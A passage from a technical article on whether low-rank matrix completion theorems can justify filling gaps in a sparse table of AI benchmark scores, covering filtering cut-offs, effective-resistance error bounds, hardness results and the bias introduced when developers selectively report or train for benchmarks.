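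Counts for individual models and benchmarks give a higher figure for the May matrix. Grok 3 Beta lacks 112 of its 133 possible scores, and at least one benchmark lacks 68 of its 84. Some benchmarks lack at most 42, so the connectivity of the complement graph is at most 42. ψ is then at least (112 + 68) / 2 − 42 = 48. The known degrees also imply that ξ₁ and ξ₂ are each above 7, so γ is at least 5.1. The exact value can be calculated from the *benchpress score matrix*, which marks the benchmarks that belong to the 84-by-133 table.

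### Removing the penalty for shape

Lee and colleagues' formula penalises any table that is longer than it is wide, even a full one. A square table of about the same size would avoid that penalty. With 106 models, 106 benchmarks and exactly 25 scores in every row and column, it would have 2,650 scores, filling 23.6% of the cells. Because the table is square and every row and column has the same number of scores, γ depends on σ₂, the second singular value of the pattern of filled cells.

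The squares of the pattern's singular values add up to the number of observed cells, 2,650. The first singular value is 25 and takes up 625 of this total. The other 105 share the remaining 2,025, so the largest of them is at least √(2,025 / 105) = 4.39. This gives a γ of at least 2 × 4.39 / 25 = 0.35, comfortably below 1. But the whole left side of the inequality, even with θ set to 0, is

0.35 + √( 2 × 0.35² / (0.236 × 0.65) ) = 1.62

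An ideal square table therefore fails too, because dividing by p under the square root makes the condition harder to meet for any table with so few observed cells.

A similar calculation for the real dimensions uses the stronger version of the theorem, which is based on the largest singular value of the pattern after subtracting p from every cell. For 2,604 scores, the squares of these singular values add up to 2,604 × (1 − 0.233), or 1,997. There are at most 84 of them, so the largest is at least 4.88, γ is at least 0.40 and the left side is at least 1.89. This last figure is the best-case value, the lowest that any arrangement of that many scores could achieve with θ at 0.

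The actual arrangement of scores is far from the best case. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used a block of 4 benchmarks and 42 models with no missing scores as evidence of low rank. This block concentrates 168 scores in a small part of the table, which raises the largest singular value to at least 9.9, γ to 0.81 and the left side to 6.2.

With θ at 0, the table would need about 4,350 scores, or 39% of its cells, spread perfectly evenly to bring the best-case value below 1. If the scores were scattered at random, they would have to fill roughly 61% of the cells.

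### Benchmarks and models with too many scores

Condition A2 puts its own limit on the degrees. If some benchmark has s scores, averaging A2 over all sets of s models gives

θ ≥ | s / (mean benchmark degree) − 1 |

The theorem needs θ below 1, so no benchmark may have twice the mean number of scores, and no model may either.

Benchmarks have 2,604 / 133 = 19.6 scores on average, so the limit is twice that, or 39. The four benchmarks in the full block each have at least 42, which makes θ at least 1.14. Models have 31 scores on average, for a limit of 61. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (79 scores), GPT-5 (67) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (65) all exceed the limit, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone raises θ to about 1.55.

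The full inequality is stricter than the limit of twice the mean. At this fill, it fails once θ passes 0.29, even with γ at 0, so every benchmark would need between 14 and 25 scores and every model between 23 and 39. Zeng and Papailiopoulos count 23 benchmarks with at least 30 scores, which puts them above the benchmark range. Of the 27 models whose score counts they list, 12 fall outside the model range.

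No subset of the 2,604 scores passes either. Ignoring some of the scores for popular models and benchmarks could even out the degrees. This is legitimate because if nuclear norm minimisation recovers a table from part of its scores, it also recovers it from all of them, since the extra scores only eliminate competing tables. But ignoring scores also lowers p and raises the minimum for γ.

A2 also has a problem that no arrangement of scores can fix. At rank 2, each model has two traits, which can be plotted as a point on a plane. The line from the origin through that point represents the model's profile, and it can lie at any angle across a range of 180 degrees. Among 84 models, at least 19 must have lines within an angle of about 41 degrees (180 × 19/84). These might be the 19 models that lean most heavily towards coding. Such a set provides a lot of information about one mixture of the two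 traits and much less about the opposite mixture.

A2 requires every set of 19 models to be almost equally informative about all mixtures, because 19 lies between the smallest and largest benchmark degrees in any pattern with 2,604 scores. If c is the cosine of the fan's angle, θ must be at least c / (2 − c). Here c is 0.76, so θ is at least 0.61, about twice the maximum the inequality allows. The same argument rules out small values of θ, such as 0.1, for any rank-2 table with about a quarter of its cells observed.

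The weaker form of A2, limited to the sets of models and benchmarks that occur in the pattern, might still hold.

### Failing a sufficient condition

The theorem's conditions are sufficient for recovery but not necessary. In the two-by-two table with scores of 80, 40 and 60, for example, nuclear norm minimisation correctly gives 30 for the fourth cell. But ξ₁ and ξ₂ are each 0.5, ψ is 1.41 and the coherence is 1.6, so γ is 1.6 × 2.41 × 2/3, or 2.6, and the theorem doesn't guarantee this result.

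Lee and colleagues' simulations show the same thing on a larger scale. They tested 500-by-250 tables of rank 10 or more, with ξ₁ + ξ₂ + ψ between 120 and 200. At those values γ is at least 3.4 even if every cell is observed, so none of the tables met the theorem's conditions. The success rate still varied with the pattern and the number of scores, so the method recovered some of the tables.

The best-case value is also a poor guide to how well BenchPress does on different collections of real scores.

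| Matrix | Models × benchmarks | Filled | Best-case value (must be below 1) | Median error, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BenchPress, May 2026 | 84 × 133 | 23.3% | 1.89 | 4.63 |
| BenchPress, August 2026 | 129 × 253 | 15.0% | 2.42 | 4.43 |
| HELM | 83 × 207 | 56.9% | 0.59 | 2.87 |
| Every Eval Ever | 653 × 498 | 7.7% | 2.23 | 2.89 |

Of the four, only HELM has enough scores that the guarantee could apply, though its shape makes it fail the conditions in Lee and colleagues' original version. Every Eval Ever clearly fails, but its median error is almost the same as HELM's, and BenchPress improves on a simple guess by more there than on HELM. These errors were measured by hiding cells that somebody had chosen to fill, so they are evidence only about cells of that kind, not about the whole table.

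The theorem also covers a different method, nuclear norm minimisation on scores that have exactly low rank. BenchPress applies a logit transform to scores with residuals, then fits a rank-2 correction by alternating least squares. By a standard identity, penalising the squares of the traits and weights, as BenchPress does, amounts to penalising the nuclear norm of their product. But BenchPress also caps the rank, fits a separate term for each model's average and uses a much lighter penalty, about a fiftieth of the one that Zeng and Papailiopoulos selected for nuclear norm minimisation. The cap on rank makes the search non-convex, so the proof does not apply to BenchPress.

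Changing the scale of the scores wouldn't make the guarantee apply if the table is still assumed to have rank 2. Under that assumption, the lower limits on γ and θ depend only on the table's size and which cells are observed, so they are the same for raw scores, logits and standardised scores. Rank 2 has to be assumed separately for each scale, because the logit transform generally changes a table's rank. For example, the two-by-two table above has rank 1 in raw scores but rank 2 in logits.

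Even if the matrix had met the conditions, the guarantee would have been of little use for real scores, because Lee and colleagues' error bound for noisy data is too loose.

Without a guarantee that holds however developers chose which scores to report, the reasons for the gaps still matter. A prediction for an empty cell has to rely on evidence specific to that cell, such as how its model and benchmark connect to the rest of the matrix and what is known about why the score is missing.

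### What filtering does to the graph

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried several cut-offs besides the one they adopted. Stricter ones generally bring the matrix closer to the theorem's conditions.

| Minimum per model / per benchmark | Models × benchmarks | Filled | Empty cells left | Best-case value | Median error, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 181 × 304 | 7.6% | 50,847 | 4.36 | 4.92 |
| 15 / 8 (adopted) | 84 × 133 | 23.3% | 8,568 | 1.89 | 4.63 |
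| 10 / 16 | 112 × 70 | 28.6% | 5,594 | 1.64 | 4.79 |
| 20 / 8 | 49 × 110 | 35.0% | 3,505 | 1.58 | 4.05 |
| 15 / 12 | 61 × 81 | 36.7% | 3,130 | 1.30 | 3.92 |
| 20 / 12 | 41 × 69 | 47.8% | 1,476 | 1.14 | 3.91 |
| 15 / 16 | 53 × 53 | 47.6% | 1,472 | 0.99 | 3.83 |

Filtering narrows the possible range of degrees. The cut-off sets the minimum, and the number of remaining models sets the maximum for each benchmark. A benchmark can have 8 to 84 scores in the adopted matrix and 16 to 53 in the 53-by-53 matrix. The mean in the 53-by-53 matrix is 25.2, so a benchmark would need scores from at least 51 of the 53 models to exceed twice the mean. That matrix also happens to be square, which removes the shape penalty.

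For the strictest filter that leaves any data, the left side has a best-case value of 0.99, just under the limit, but that value assumes θ is 0. Applying the fan argument to sets of 25 models raises θ to at least 0.05 and the left side to 1.02, so the filter still fails. It would fail only narrowly if the scores were spread perfectly, but they are not.

The median error falls along with the best-case value in every row but one. Each error comes from a different set of scores, so this doesn't show that filtering improves predictions. Testing that would require predicting the same hidden scores with and without the sparse rows and columns.

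Stricter filtering also removes most of the empty cells that people want to fill. The 53-by-53 matrix is a subset of the adopted one, with 31 fewer models and 80 fewer benchmarks. It keeps 1,472 of the adopted matrix's 8,568 empty cells, a reduction of 83%, and excludes 97% of the empty cells in the unfiltered collection. A new model with five published scores falls below every cut-off in the table, as does a benchmark that only five developers' models have taken, and these are the cases where a prediction would save the most testing.

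Raising the cut-offs further soon empties the matrix, as happens at 20 scores per model and 16 per benchmark. Removing a benchmark with too few scores also removes a score from each model tested on it, which can push some of those models below their own cut-off. Removing those models leaves other benchmarks with fewer scores, which can lead to further removals.

An analyst could instead estimate the benchmark weights from the dense part of the matrix, then estimate a sparse model's traits from its few scores. The predictions for that model would still depend on those scores, however well connected the dense part was.

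## Why some missing cells are recoverable and others are not

The fixed-pattern theorems are about recovering a whole table, and they give no guarantee for the BenchPress matrix. But most readers want only one cell, such as a particular model's score on a particular exam. Some missing cells can be estimated accurately even when others in the same table cannot. If the scores follow a simple enough statistical model, the expected error for each missing cell can be calculated from the observation graph.

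### Routes as resistors

Suppose the score of model i on benchmark j is αᵢ + βⱼ + eᵢⱼ, where αᵢ is a model offset, βⱼ is a benchmark offset and eᵢⱼ is a residual. The residuals are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. This is the BenchPress formula without its rank-2 correction.

In a two-by-two table with one gap, the prediction is now b + c − a instead of bc/a. The offsets of Model 1 and Benchmark X cancel, leaving the two offsets that make up the missing score. With the scores 80, 40 and 60, this gives 20, while the rank-1 rule gave 30, so the choice of model matters. The residuals of the three known scores remain in the prediction, and because they are independent, their variances add to 3σ². If σ is 5 points, the typical error is 5√3, or about 8.7 points. If ten such routes link the model to the benchmark and share no cells, averaging them divides the variance by ten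 and reduces the typical error to about 2.7 points.

In real tables, routes overlap and differ in length, so a plain average is not the best way to combine them. Any linear prediction gives each observed score a weight w. The prediction is right on average for all possible offsets only if the weights add up to 1 in the model's row, 1 in the benchmark's column, and 0 in every other row and column. An electric current obeys the same rules if one unit enters the graph at the model and leaves at the benchmark, because the current flowing into any other dot equals the current flowing out.

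The variance of the prediction is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. If each line is a one-ohm resistor and the weights are currents, that sum is the power lost as heat. Physical currents minimize this loss (Thomson's principle). The smallest loss for one unit of current is the effective resistance R between the two dots, so the lowest achievable variance is σ²R. Three resistors in a row have a resistance of 3, and ten such rows side by side have 0.3, which matches the figures above. With one route of three cells and another of five, the current splits 5 to 3 in favour of the shorter one, and R is 1.875.

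*Entry-Specific Matrix Estimation under Arbitrary Sampling Patterns* (Chen, Xi and Yu, 2024) proves that ordinary least squares gives this electrical prediction for every connected pair, whatever the pattern of observed cells. When the residuals follow a normal distribution, no unbiased method has a lower variance. Biased methods can't do much better, because for any additive table there is another so similar that every method has an expected squared error of at least 2σ²R/27 on one of the two.

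They checked the formula on simulated data of a kind economists use, where each person is observed with a treatment at some times and without it at others. The treatment's effect on one person at one time is the difference between two predictions, one from the table with treatment and one from the table without, so the total resistance is the sum of the two effective resistances. The observed cells formed a thinning staircase, and most missing cells had no three-cell route. Over 1,000 repetitions with σ² set to 0.01, the squared error divided by the total resistance clustered around 0.01, as predicted. The simulation confirms the mathematics, but it doesn't show that benchmark scores are additive.

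Long routes can predict a missing cell well if there are enough of them. Another example divides the rows and columns into groups and observes each group of rows only on its own columns and the next group's. With 1,000 rows in ten groups, no three-cell route links the first row to the last column, but about 100 separate routes of some 20 cells do. R is at most about 0.2, so the error is at most about 2.2 points when σ is 5.

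As in Agarwal and colleagues' condition, the pattern of observed cells can depend on the offsets but not on the residuals. The variance formula also requires the residuals to be independent. If a laboratory runs all of one model's tests with unusually generous settings, those scores shift together, and averaging over more routes through that model's row will not remove the shift.

### A new model and a new benchmark

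If a new model has five scores and a new benchmark has eight, all the current in the circuit leaves the model through five resistors, which add at least 1/5 to R, and reaches the benchmark through eight, which add at least 1/8. R is therefore at least 0.325, however many other cells are filled. If the eight models that took the new benchmark also have scores on all five of the new model's benchmarks, and no other cells carry current, R is 0.35. If only one cell connects the new model's side of the table to the new benchmark's side, that cell adds 1, and R is at least 1.325.

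σ²R is the variance of the error in the two offsets. A measured score also has its own residual, which no other cell can predict, so the variance of the gap between prediction and measurement is σ²(R + 1). The table uses a σ of 5 points.

| Situation | R | Error in the offsets | Error against a measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One route of three cells | 3 | 8.7 | 10.0 |
| Five and eight scores, one linking cell | at least 1.325 | at least 5.8 | at least 7.6 |
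| Five and eight scores, all 40 linking cells | 0.35 | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| Ten separate routes of three cells | 0.3 | 2.7 | 5.7 |

More tests of the new model would help, but even with unlimited tests, the offsets would still have an error of about 1.8 points because the benchmark has only eight scores.

In a connected graph, the effective resistances of all the observed cells add up to the number of dots minus one. For the 84-by-133 matrix, that total is 216, shared among 2,604 observed cells, for an average of 0.083. Hiding an average cell removes its resistor and raises its resistance to about 0.09. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that if the rows and columns are sorted by coverage, the corner where the rows and columns with the fewest scores meet is almost entirely empty. A missing cell there whose model has 15 scores and whose benchmark has 8, just enough to pass the filter, has a resistance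 of at least 0.19, more than twice that of the average hidden cell.

This doubling may add little to the error against a measured score, which is about 5.2 points for the average hidden cell and could be as low as 5.5 for the one in the corner. If scores really were additive, with independent residuals of 5 points, the empty corner would be almost as predictable as the rest.

BenchPress's own errors will differ somewhat, because it works on a logit scale and sets its offsets by plain averages instead of least squares.

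### What two factors add to the requirement

With two factors as well as offsets, a new model and a new benchmark each have three unknown numbers instead of one. Five scores are enough to estimate the model's three unknowns, with two scores to spare. Suppose everything about the other models and benchmarks were known exactly. For a benchmark similar to the five already run, the model's unknowns would contribute about 3/5 to the variance, in units of σ², instead of 1/5 with the offset alone. The new benchmark's unknowns would contribute about 3/8 instead of 1/8. Excluding the new score's own residual, the total would rise from 0.325 to 0.975 and the error from 2.9 to 4.9 points.

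The choice of the five benchmarks can matter more than their number. Suppose there is a single factor, and the target benchmark has a weight of 1 on it. If the five known benchmarks have weights of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, the model's unknowns contribute 0.6, for an error of 3.9 points. If the weights are −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the contribution is 10.2 and the error is 16 points. The observation graph is the same in both cases. Scores on five coding tests may predict the score on a sixth well and the score on a test of web research very poorly, even when many routes in the graph lead to it.

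BenchPress's penalty on large traits prevents such wild predictions, but it also makes the method less accurate for models whose profiles really are unusual. In a test on 27 newly released models with five known scores each, Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a median error of 4.83 points. If the errors are normally distributed, that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7.2 points, close to the 7.0 from the rough calculation above once the new score's own residual is included. This agreement is not evidence for the calculation, because the value of 5 points for σ was only an illustration.

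Nobody has a formula as exact as σ²R for tables with several factors, and Chen and colleagues leave that case open. For rank 1, they count K, the largest number of routes that can connect the model to the benchmark without sharing a cell. K is also the smallest number of observed cells whose removal would disconnect the two. No method can guarantee a squared error below the order of σ²/K, and K can't exceed five for a model with five scores. Their method multiplies and divides along each route and combines the results. Its error bound shrinks as 1/√K but grows exponentially with the length of the longest route used, because each extra multiplication compounds the noise. The upper and lower bounds therefore match only when there are many short routes.

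### Dense blocks and thin edges

In *Entry-Specific Bounds for Low-Rank Matrix Completion under Highly Non-Uniform Sampling*, the same three researchers allow any rank r but assume that cells are observed at random, with probabilities that vary widely across the table. They prove that the error for a cell is at least of the order of

σ √(r / s)

where s is the expected number of scores in the cell's row or in its column, whichever is smaller. The constant is unspecified, so the result can't be turned into points, but it again makes the thinner of the two the bottleneck.

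They also give a method that comes close to this limit in some tables. It picks a well-covered block of rows and columns, adds the target's own row and column, and completes only that smaller table. For example, a table's upper left quarter might be well filled, its lower right quarter almost empty, and the other two in between. To predict a cell in the almost empty quarter, the method uses the filled quarter plus the scores that link the target's model and benchmark to it. The error then depends on the number of linking scores, not on how empty the table is around the target. They report that the theory agreed with simulations on 100-by-100 tables of rank 2, including one where each cell had a 5% chance of being observed in the almost empty quarter and 30% elsewhere.

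Leaving out data helps here because this completion method divides each observed score by the probability of observing it. A score with a 1% chance of being observed is multiplied by 100, along with its noise. With least squares on an additive table, an extra score can't increase the variance of the estimates, just as adding a resistor to a circuit can't raise the resistance between two points. The result is therefore not a general reason to discard sparse rows from an evaluation matrix.

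The method also assumes that the rows and columns can be sorted so that the chance of observing a cell never increases along a row or down a column. Evaluation matrices probably violate this assumption. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that developers often report newer models on different benchmarks from older models, so an old model can be more likely than a new one to have a score on an old benchmark but less likely to have one on a new benchmark.

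### Guarantees for average errors

A guarantee about the average error is easier to obtain than one for each cell. Foucart, Needell and colleagues (2019), in *Weighted matrix completion from non-random, non-uniform sampling patterns*, give every cell a weight, the product of a model weight and a benchmark weight, and bound the weighted average of the squared errors. Popular models and benchmarks can get large weights, so the guarantee concentrates on the cells that the data support. The method divides each observed score by the square root of its cell's weight, finds the closest table of rank r, and divides by the square root again. Leaving aside a constant, the typical weighted error is at most

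(βrλ + σμ √(r log d)) / √(sum of all weights)

for a d-by-d table whose scores are no larger than β. Here λ measures the mismatch between the weights and the pattern of observed cells, and μ is large when the pattern has many scores in cells with little weight. Anyone who has the pattern can compute both.

The bound is too loose to use for the BenchPress matrix. With equal weights, rank 2, scores up to 100, and the most even arrangement possible, the bound's noise-free term is already about 40 points.

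Unequal weights also make errors count less in the cells that a reader is most likely to ask about. If a cell's weight is proportional to the number of scores for its model times the number for its benchmark, a cell for a model with 79 scores and a benchmark with 42 counts about 20 times as much as one for a model with 21 and a benchmark with 8. When errors are squared, an error of 4 points in the first cell counts as much as one of nearly 18 points in the second. Lee and colleagues also object that a small weighted error does not guarantee accuracy in every cell.

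Foucart and colleagues also give an example in which many cells are observed but recovery can still fail. In it, 1,000 models and 1,000 benchmarks are arranged around a ring, and each model is tested only on the 100 or so benchmarks nearest to it. This gives about 100,000 observed cells (d^(5/3) for d = 1,000), which would be more than enough to recover a rank-1 table if they were scattered at random. They show that with this pattern, when the noise is about as large as the scores, no method can recover every rank-1 table much better than guessing zero everywhere.

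The failure can occur even without noise. Suppose that 250 neighbouring models score 100 on the 250 benchmarks on the opposite side of the ring, and that all other scores are 0. This table has rank 1, but none of the high scores is observed, so the observed data are identical to those from a table of zeros.

Yet the same ring is nearly ideal for an additive table. The effective resistance between a model and the benchmark directly opposite is about 0.022, barely above the minimum of 0.020 for any missing cell whose row and column have about 100 scores each. In an additive table, high scores can't be confined to a block of missing cells, because a model that does well on the far benchmarks must do equally well on the near ones. Whether a missing cell is recoverable therefore depends on both the graph and the assumptions made about the scores.

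*A Deterministic Theory of Low Rank Matrix Completion* (Chatterjee, 2019) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for stable recovery, but only for a sequence of ever larger tables. Recovery is stable if any two low-rank tables with bounded entries that nearly agree on the observed cells must also nearly agree on average over the whole table. Each table's pattern of observed cells can be drawn as a square, shaded by the local share of observed cells after a suitable reordering of rows and columns. As the tables grow, these squares approach a limit. Stable recovery is possible if and only if the blank part of that limit has zero area.

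Reordering the rows and columns matters because it can reveal disconnected blocks in a table that looks evenly filled. If even-numbered models take only the even-numbered benchmarks, and odd-numbered models only the odd ones, the observed cells form a checkerboard over the whole table. Sorting the even numbers first separates these cells into two blocks with no models or benchmarks in common.

When the condition holds, nuclear norm minimisation approximately recovers the table, provided that the recovered entries are also kept within a known size limit, such as the one percentage scores have. Chatterjee believes this restriction is necessary but has no example to prove it.

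The condition fails for any sequence of tables in which the share of observed cells shrinks to zero, even if those cells are chosen at random. With so few observed cells, two tables can differ almost only on those cells, or agree on them and differ elsewhere, and the definition of stability covers every such pair. The BenchPress matrix became emptier as it grew, but two snapshots cannot show whether its observed share would shrink to zero. The theorem also gives no guarantee for any single table, and the average error can shrink to zero while the predictions for one model with few observed scores remain completely wrong.

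### What algebra can settle

Algebra can be used to study the more basic question of how many low-rank tables fit a given set of exact scores. Pimentel-Alarcón, Boston and Nowak (2015), in *A Characterization of Deterministic Sampling Patterns for Low-Rank Matrix Completion*, start from the fact that choosing a benchmark's r weights can normally match r of its scores, whatever the models' traits are. One more score on that benchmark adds one constraint on the traits. For d models, the traits contain r(d − r) numbers that matter, so at least that many non-redundant constraints are needed.

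To avoid redundancy, any n of the chosen benchmarks, each with r + 1 scores, must together involve at least n/r + r models. At rank 2, for example, benchmarks that involve only ten models can supply at most 16 useful constraints. If r(d − r) benchmarks meet this condition, where d is the number of models, almost every rank-r table has only finitely many completions, though there may be more than one, just as a quadratic equation can have two solutions. The completion is unique if a further d − r benchmarks meet a stricter condition, that any n of them together involve at least n + r models.

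For 84 models at rank 2, the theorem requires 164 benchmarks, but the BenchPress matrix has only 133. The requirement is this high because each benchmark counts as only one constraint, however many scores it has. Swapping the roles of models and benchmarks makes the shortfall worse, because the theorem then requires 262 models.

Tsakiris (2020), in *Low-Rank Matrix Completion Theory via Plücker Coordinates*, removes that restriction. He also writes that key technical arguments in the earlier work are "now known to be problematic" and proves replacement conditions that are sufficient for finitely many completions or for a unique one. A benchmark with s scores can now supply up to s − r constraints. The BenchPress matrix has up to 2,338 constraints, and uniqueness at rank 2 requires 246. The constraints must also divide into three suitable groups drawn from separate sets of benchmarks, so the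 count alone doesn't prove uniqueness.

A simple linear-algebra test can check any proposed group, but failing to find suitable groups doesn't prove that the completion isn't unique. Tsakiris gives an example with 18 observed cells in a six-by-five matrix of rank 2. That is the smallest number possible, so removing any one of them would leave infinitely many completions. The pattern doesn't meet his condition for uniqueness, yet a computer algebra calculation showed that the completion is unique. Nicklasson and Tsakiris (2025), in *The Determinantal Matroid*, still treat whether a completion is unique as a subtler question than whether there are finitely many.

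Even a proof that a table has only one completion would not produce the missing scores, and Lee and colleagues point out that the algebraic work gives no practical algorithm for finding them. It also gives no control over noise. A result that holds for "almost every" table excludes only exact coincidences, such as a = 0 in the two-by-two rule. It still covers tables where a is so close to zero that small errors grow large.

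Real scores have residuals, so the 430 free numbers of a rank-2 table this size will almost never match all 2,604 scores exactly. When no exact rank-2 completion exists, an analyst has to look for the best approximate fit. *On Deterministic Sampling Patterns for Robust Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2017) extends the conditions to tables with a few corrupted entries, which could cover copying mistakes but not a small residual in every cell.

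### Why no efficient method works for every pattern

Finding a low-rank completion can be extremely slow even when one is known to exist. *Computational Limits for Matrix Completion* (Hardt, Meka and colleagues, 2014) shows this by turning an exam-scheduling problem into a table. Exams that share students can't have the same time slot. Each exam has a row and a column in the table. A cell contains 1 if its row and column are for the same exam, and 0 if they are for two exams that share students. The other cells are empty.

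If four slots are enough, writing 1 for each pair in the same slot and 0 for every other pair gives a completion of rank 4, with one factor per slot. Hardt and colleagues prove an approximate converse, that any completion of fixed rank whose entries are not too large can be turned into a timetable with a fixed number of slots. A fast completion method would therefore solve a timetabling problem that experts believe has no fast solution.

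The difficulty remains even when 90% of the cells are visible, the true table has rank 4 and is incoherent, and the method may return a table of any fixed rank, such as 100. It also remains when the method only has to match the visible entries approximately. *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (Chawin and Haviv, 2025) reaches similar conclusions assuming only that P ≠ NP. Its results apply to sufficiently large ranks and allow errors of up to 1/7 in entries no larger than 1, even when the true table has the lowest possible coherence.

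These results concern the worst tables anyone could construct, and how the running time grows with table size. They don't show that a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks is hard to complete, and there is no reason to think AI scores encode scheduling puzzles. But they are another reason why a guarantee that covers every pattern of missing cells must assume more about the scores than low rank and incoherence. One such assumption is that the table is additive. In that case, Chen and colleagues' method handles any pattern in a time that grows only as the cube of the number of models and benchmarks, and it identifies the cells that no route reaches.

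## When a score's value affects whether it is reported

The fixed-pattern theorems take the observed cells as given, so a developer's motives are irrelevant when scores are exact, but those motives matter when scores are noisy.

Suppose Model 2 in the two-by-two table scored 30 on Benchmark Y, and its developer hides every result below 35. The other three scores are 80, 40 and 60, so the rank-1 rule still gives 30. Hiding the score for being low does no harm here, since the published scores are exactly what the factors imply. Lee and colleagues' Theorem 7 extends this to larger tables. It covers every set of cells that meets its conditions, even one picked after seeing the whole table. A developer's choices can still make those conditions fail, for example by concentrating scores on a few popular benchmarks.

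Theorem 8, the version for noisy scores, also assumes that the errors in the observed cells are independent and that, for each error e, the average of exp(te) is at most exp(σ²t²/2) for every t ≥ 0. When t is small, the average of exp(te) is about 1 + t × (average error), and the bound is about 1 + σ²t²/2. If the average error is above zero, the bound fails for small enough t > 0, whatever the value of σ. The assumption therefore rules out published scores that are too high on average, as happens when developers withhold disappointing results.

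### Publishing only the positive residuals

Suppose residuals follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points, and a developer publishes a result only if its residual is positive. Positive residuals then average 5 × √(2/π), or 4.0 points, and negative ones average −4.0. If the low-rank factors imply 60 on every benchmark, published scores average 64 and withheld scores average 56. A predictor fitted to the published scores gives 64 for a missing cell, which is on average 8 points too high if the developer withheld the score and 4 points too high if nobody ran the test.

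The overstatement reaches the full 8 points only if every score used for the prediction passed the same filter. If rivals supply a third of the model's scores and choose the benchmarks without regard to the results, the row's average residual falls to 2.7 and the overstatement to 6.7.

The published scores fit a table of values 4 points too high better than they fit the true low-rank values. Their typical (root-mean-square) distance is 3 points from the inflated values and 5 points from the true ones. Testing on held-out scores does not reveal this bias, because those scores went through the same selection. Selection also leaves the total squared error unchanged, since squaring removes the errors' signs, so Burnwal and Vidyasagar's loose bound still holds.

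In an additive table, the bias favours a developer that withholds results. If only one developer filters its results, its models' offsets rise by 4 points and the benchmark offsets stay the same on average, so predictions for other developers' models remain unbiased. If every developer filters equally, all predictions are 4 points too high, but comparisons between models' predicted scores remain fair.

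Developers probably select results less strictly than an absolute rule would require. If a developer publishes positive residuals with probability a and negative ones with probability b, the published residuals average 4(a − b)/(a + b) and the unpublished ones average −4(a − b)/(2 − a − b).

| Chance of publishing a positive residual | Chance of publishing a negative one | Published average | Unpublished average | Gap |
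|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | +4.0 | −4.0 | 8.0 |
| 100% | 50% | +1.3 | −4.0 | 5.3 |
| 75% | 25% | +2.0 | −2.0 | 4.0 |
| 60% | 40% | +0.8 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| 35% | 12% | +2.0 | −0.6 | 2.6 |

The last row has about the same share of filled cells as the 84-by-133 BenchPress matrix. Positive residuals are about three times as likely to be reported as negative ones, as in the 75% and 25% case, but the gap is smaller because most of the missing scores are missing for reasons unrelated to poor results.

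Residuals average zero over all cells. If a share p of the cells is published with an average residual of m, the unpublished cells must therefore average −mp/(1 − p), and the gap between the two averages is m/(1 − p). The same m gives a larger gap in a row with more published scores. If m were 2 points, the gap would be 4.9 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has 79 of 133 possible scores, and 2.4 points for Grok 3 Beta, which has 21.

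### Factors, omitted factors and luck

A developer that runs an expensive test only on its strongest models is selecting on the factors. This makes the degrees uneven, which weakens the theorems' conditions, but the residuals of the published scores still average zero, so a predictor that accounts for the models' strength can avoid bias. BenchPress might still be somewhat biased, because it standardises each benchmark over only the models that have scores.

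Predictions are biased when developers choose which scores to report based on a factor that affects the scores but is missing from the predictor. Suppose half of all models are good at using tools and gain 5 points on every tool-based benchmark, while the other half lose 5 points. Developers publish tool-based results only for the first half. A predictor without a tool-use factor treats the 5-point gain as part of each benchmark's average, so it overestimates the other models' missing scores by 10 points.

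Adding the factor solves the problem if skill with tools also affects benchmarks that both groups report. If it affects only the tool-based benchmarks, no published score distinguishes the two groups, and a higher rank can't help. Even in the first case, an analyst may lack the data to estimate another factor; the BenchPress scores, for example, are enough to estimate only about two.

Residuals also combine a model's lasting skill at one benchmark with luck in a particular run. Suppose the skill part has a standard deviation of 4 points and the luck part 3, which together give the 5 used above. Under the strict rule, the average withheld residual of −4.0 consists of −2.6 from skill and −1.4 from luck. An outsider who reran the withheld tests would get scores 2.6 points below the low-rank value on average, because the bad luck would not repeat. The prediction would be 6.6 points too high for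 the rerun scores, compared with 8 for the original withheld scores.

Rerunning the published tests would give scores 1.4 points lower than published, a drop too small for Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA Diamond to detect.

### Training for the benchmarks in the announcement

All of this assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is the same whether or not its developer plans to publish it. Agarwal and colleagues make this assumption explicit in their framework, where every cell has a score that testing would reveal, and the decision to observe the cell only determines whether anyone sees that score.

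The assumption fails if a developer trains its model to do well on the benchmarks it plans to report. Suppose the factors imply a score of 60 on every benchmark, and this training adds 6 points on ten of them. The developer publishes all ten scores, which average 66. A predictor then gives 66 for an eleventh benchmark, on which the model would score about 60, even though the developer withheld no results.

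The empty cell could now hold either the score of the model as released, 60, or the score it would have had if the developer had planned to report that benchmark, 66. Published scores help predict the second, but somebody deciding whether to use the model needs the first. If the training also raises the eleventh score by 4 points, because the benchmarks test related skills, the overstatement shrinks from 6 points to 2.

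Targeted training and withholding poor results can produce the same published table, but the missing scores differ. When developers withhold poor results, the unpublished scores are below the low-rank value. Targeted training raises only the published scores and leaves the unpublished ones at that value, so published and unpublished residuals no longer balance. Corrections based on the chance of publication don't remove this effect, because even a table of every planned result would contain the inflated scores.

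### Weighting scores by their chance of publication

One way to correct for selective reporting is to weight each published score in inverse proportion to its chance of publication. Suppose 100 cells have a true score of 80 and another 100 have a true score of 40. Developers publish half of the high scores and a tenth of the low ones, so the table has 50 scores of 80 and 10 scores of 40, with an unweighted average of 73.3. Weighting makes each group count as 100 scores, which gives the correct average of 60.

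For matrix completion, the analyst divides each squared error by that cell's chance of being observed before adding up the errors. Almost any method that minimises squared error can minimise this weighted sum instead. Tobias Schnabel and colleagues applied this approach to recommendation data in 2016, estimating the probabilities before fitting the matrix. They could use logistic regression, which needs extra information about the rows or columns. For benchmarks, this could include a model's maker and release date. They could also use naive Bayes, a simple probability model that needs a small additional set of scores in which a score's value does not affect whether it is missing.

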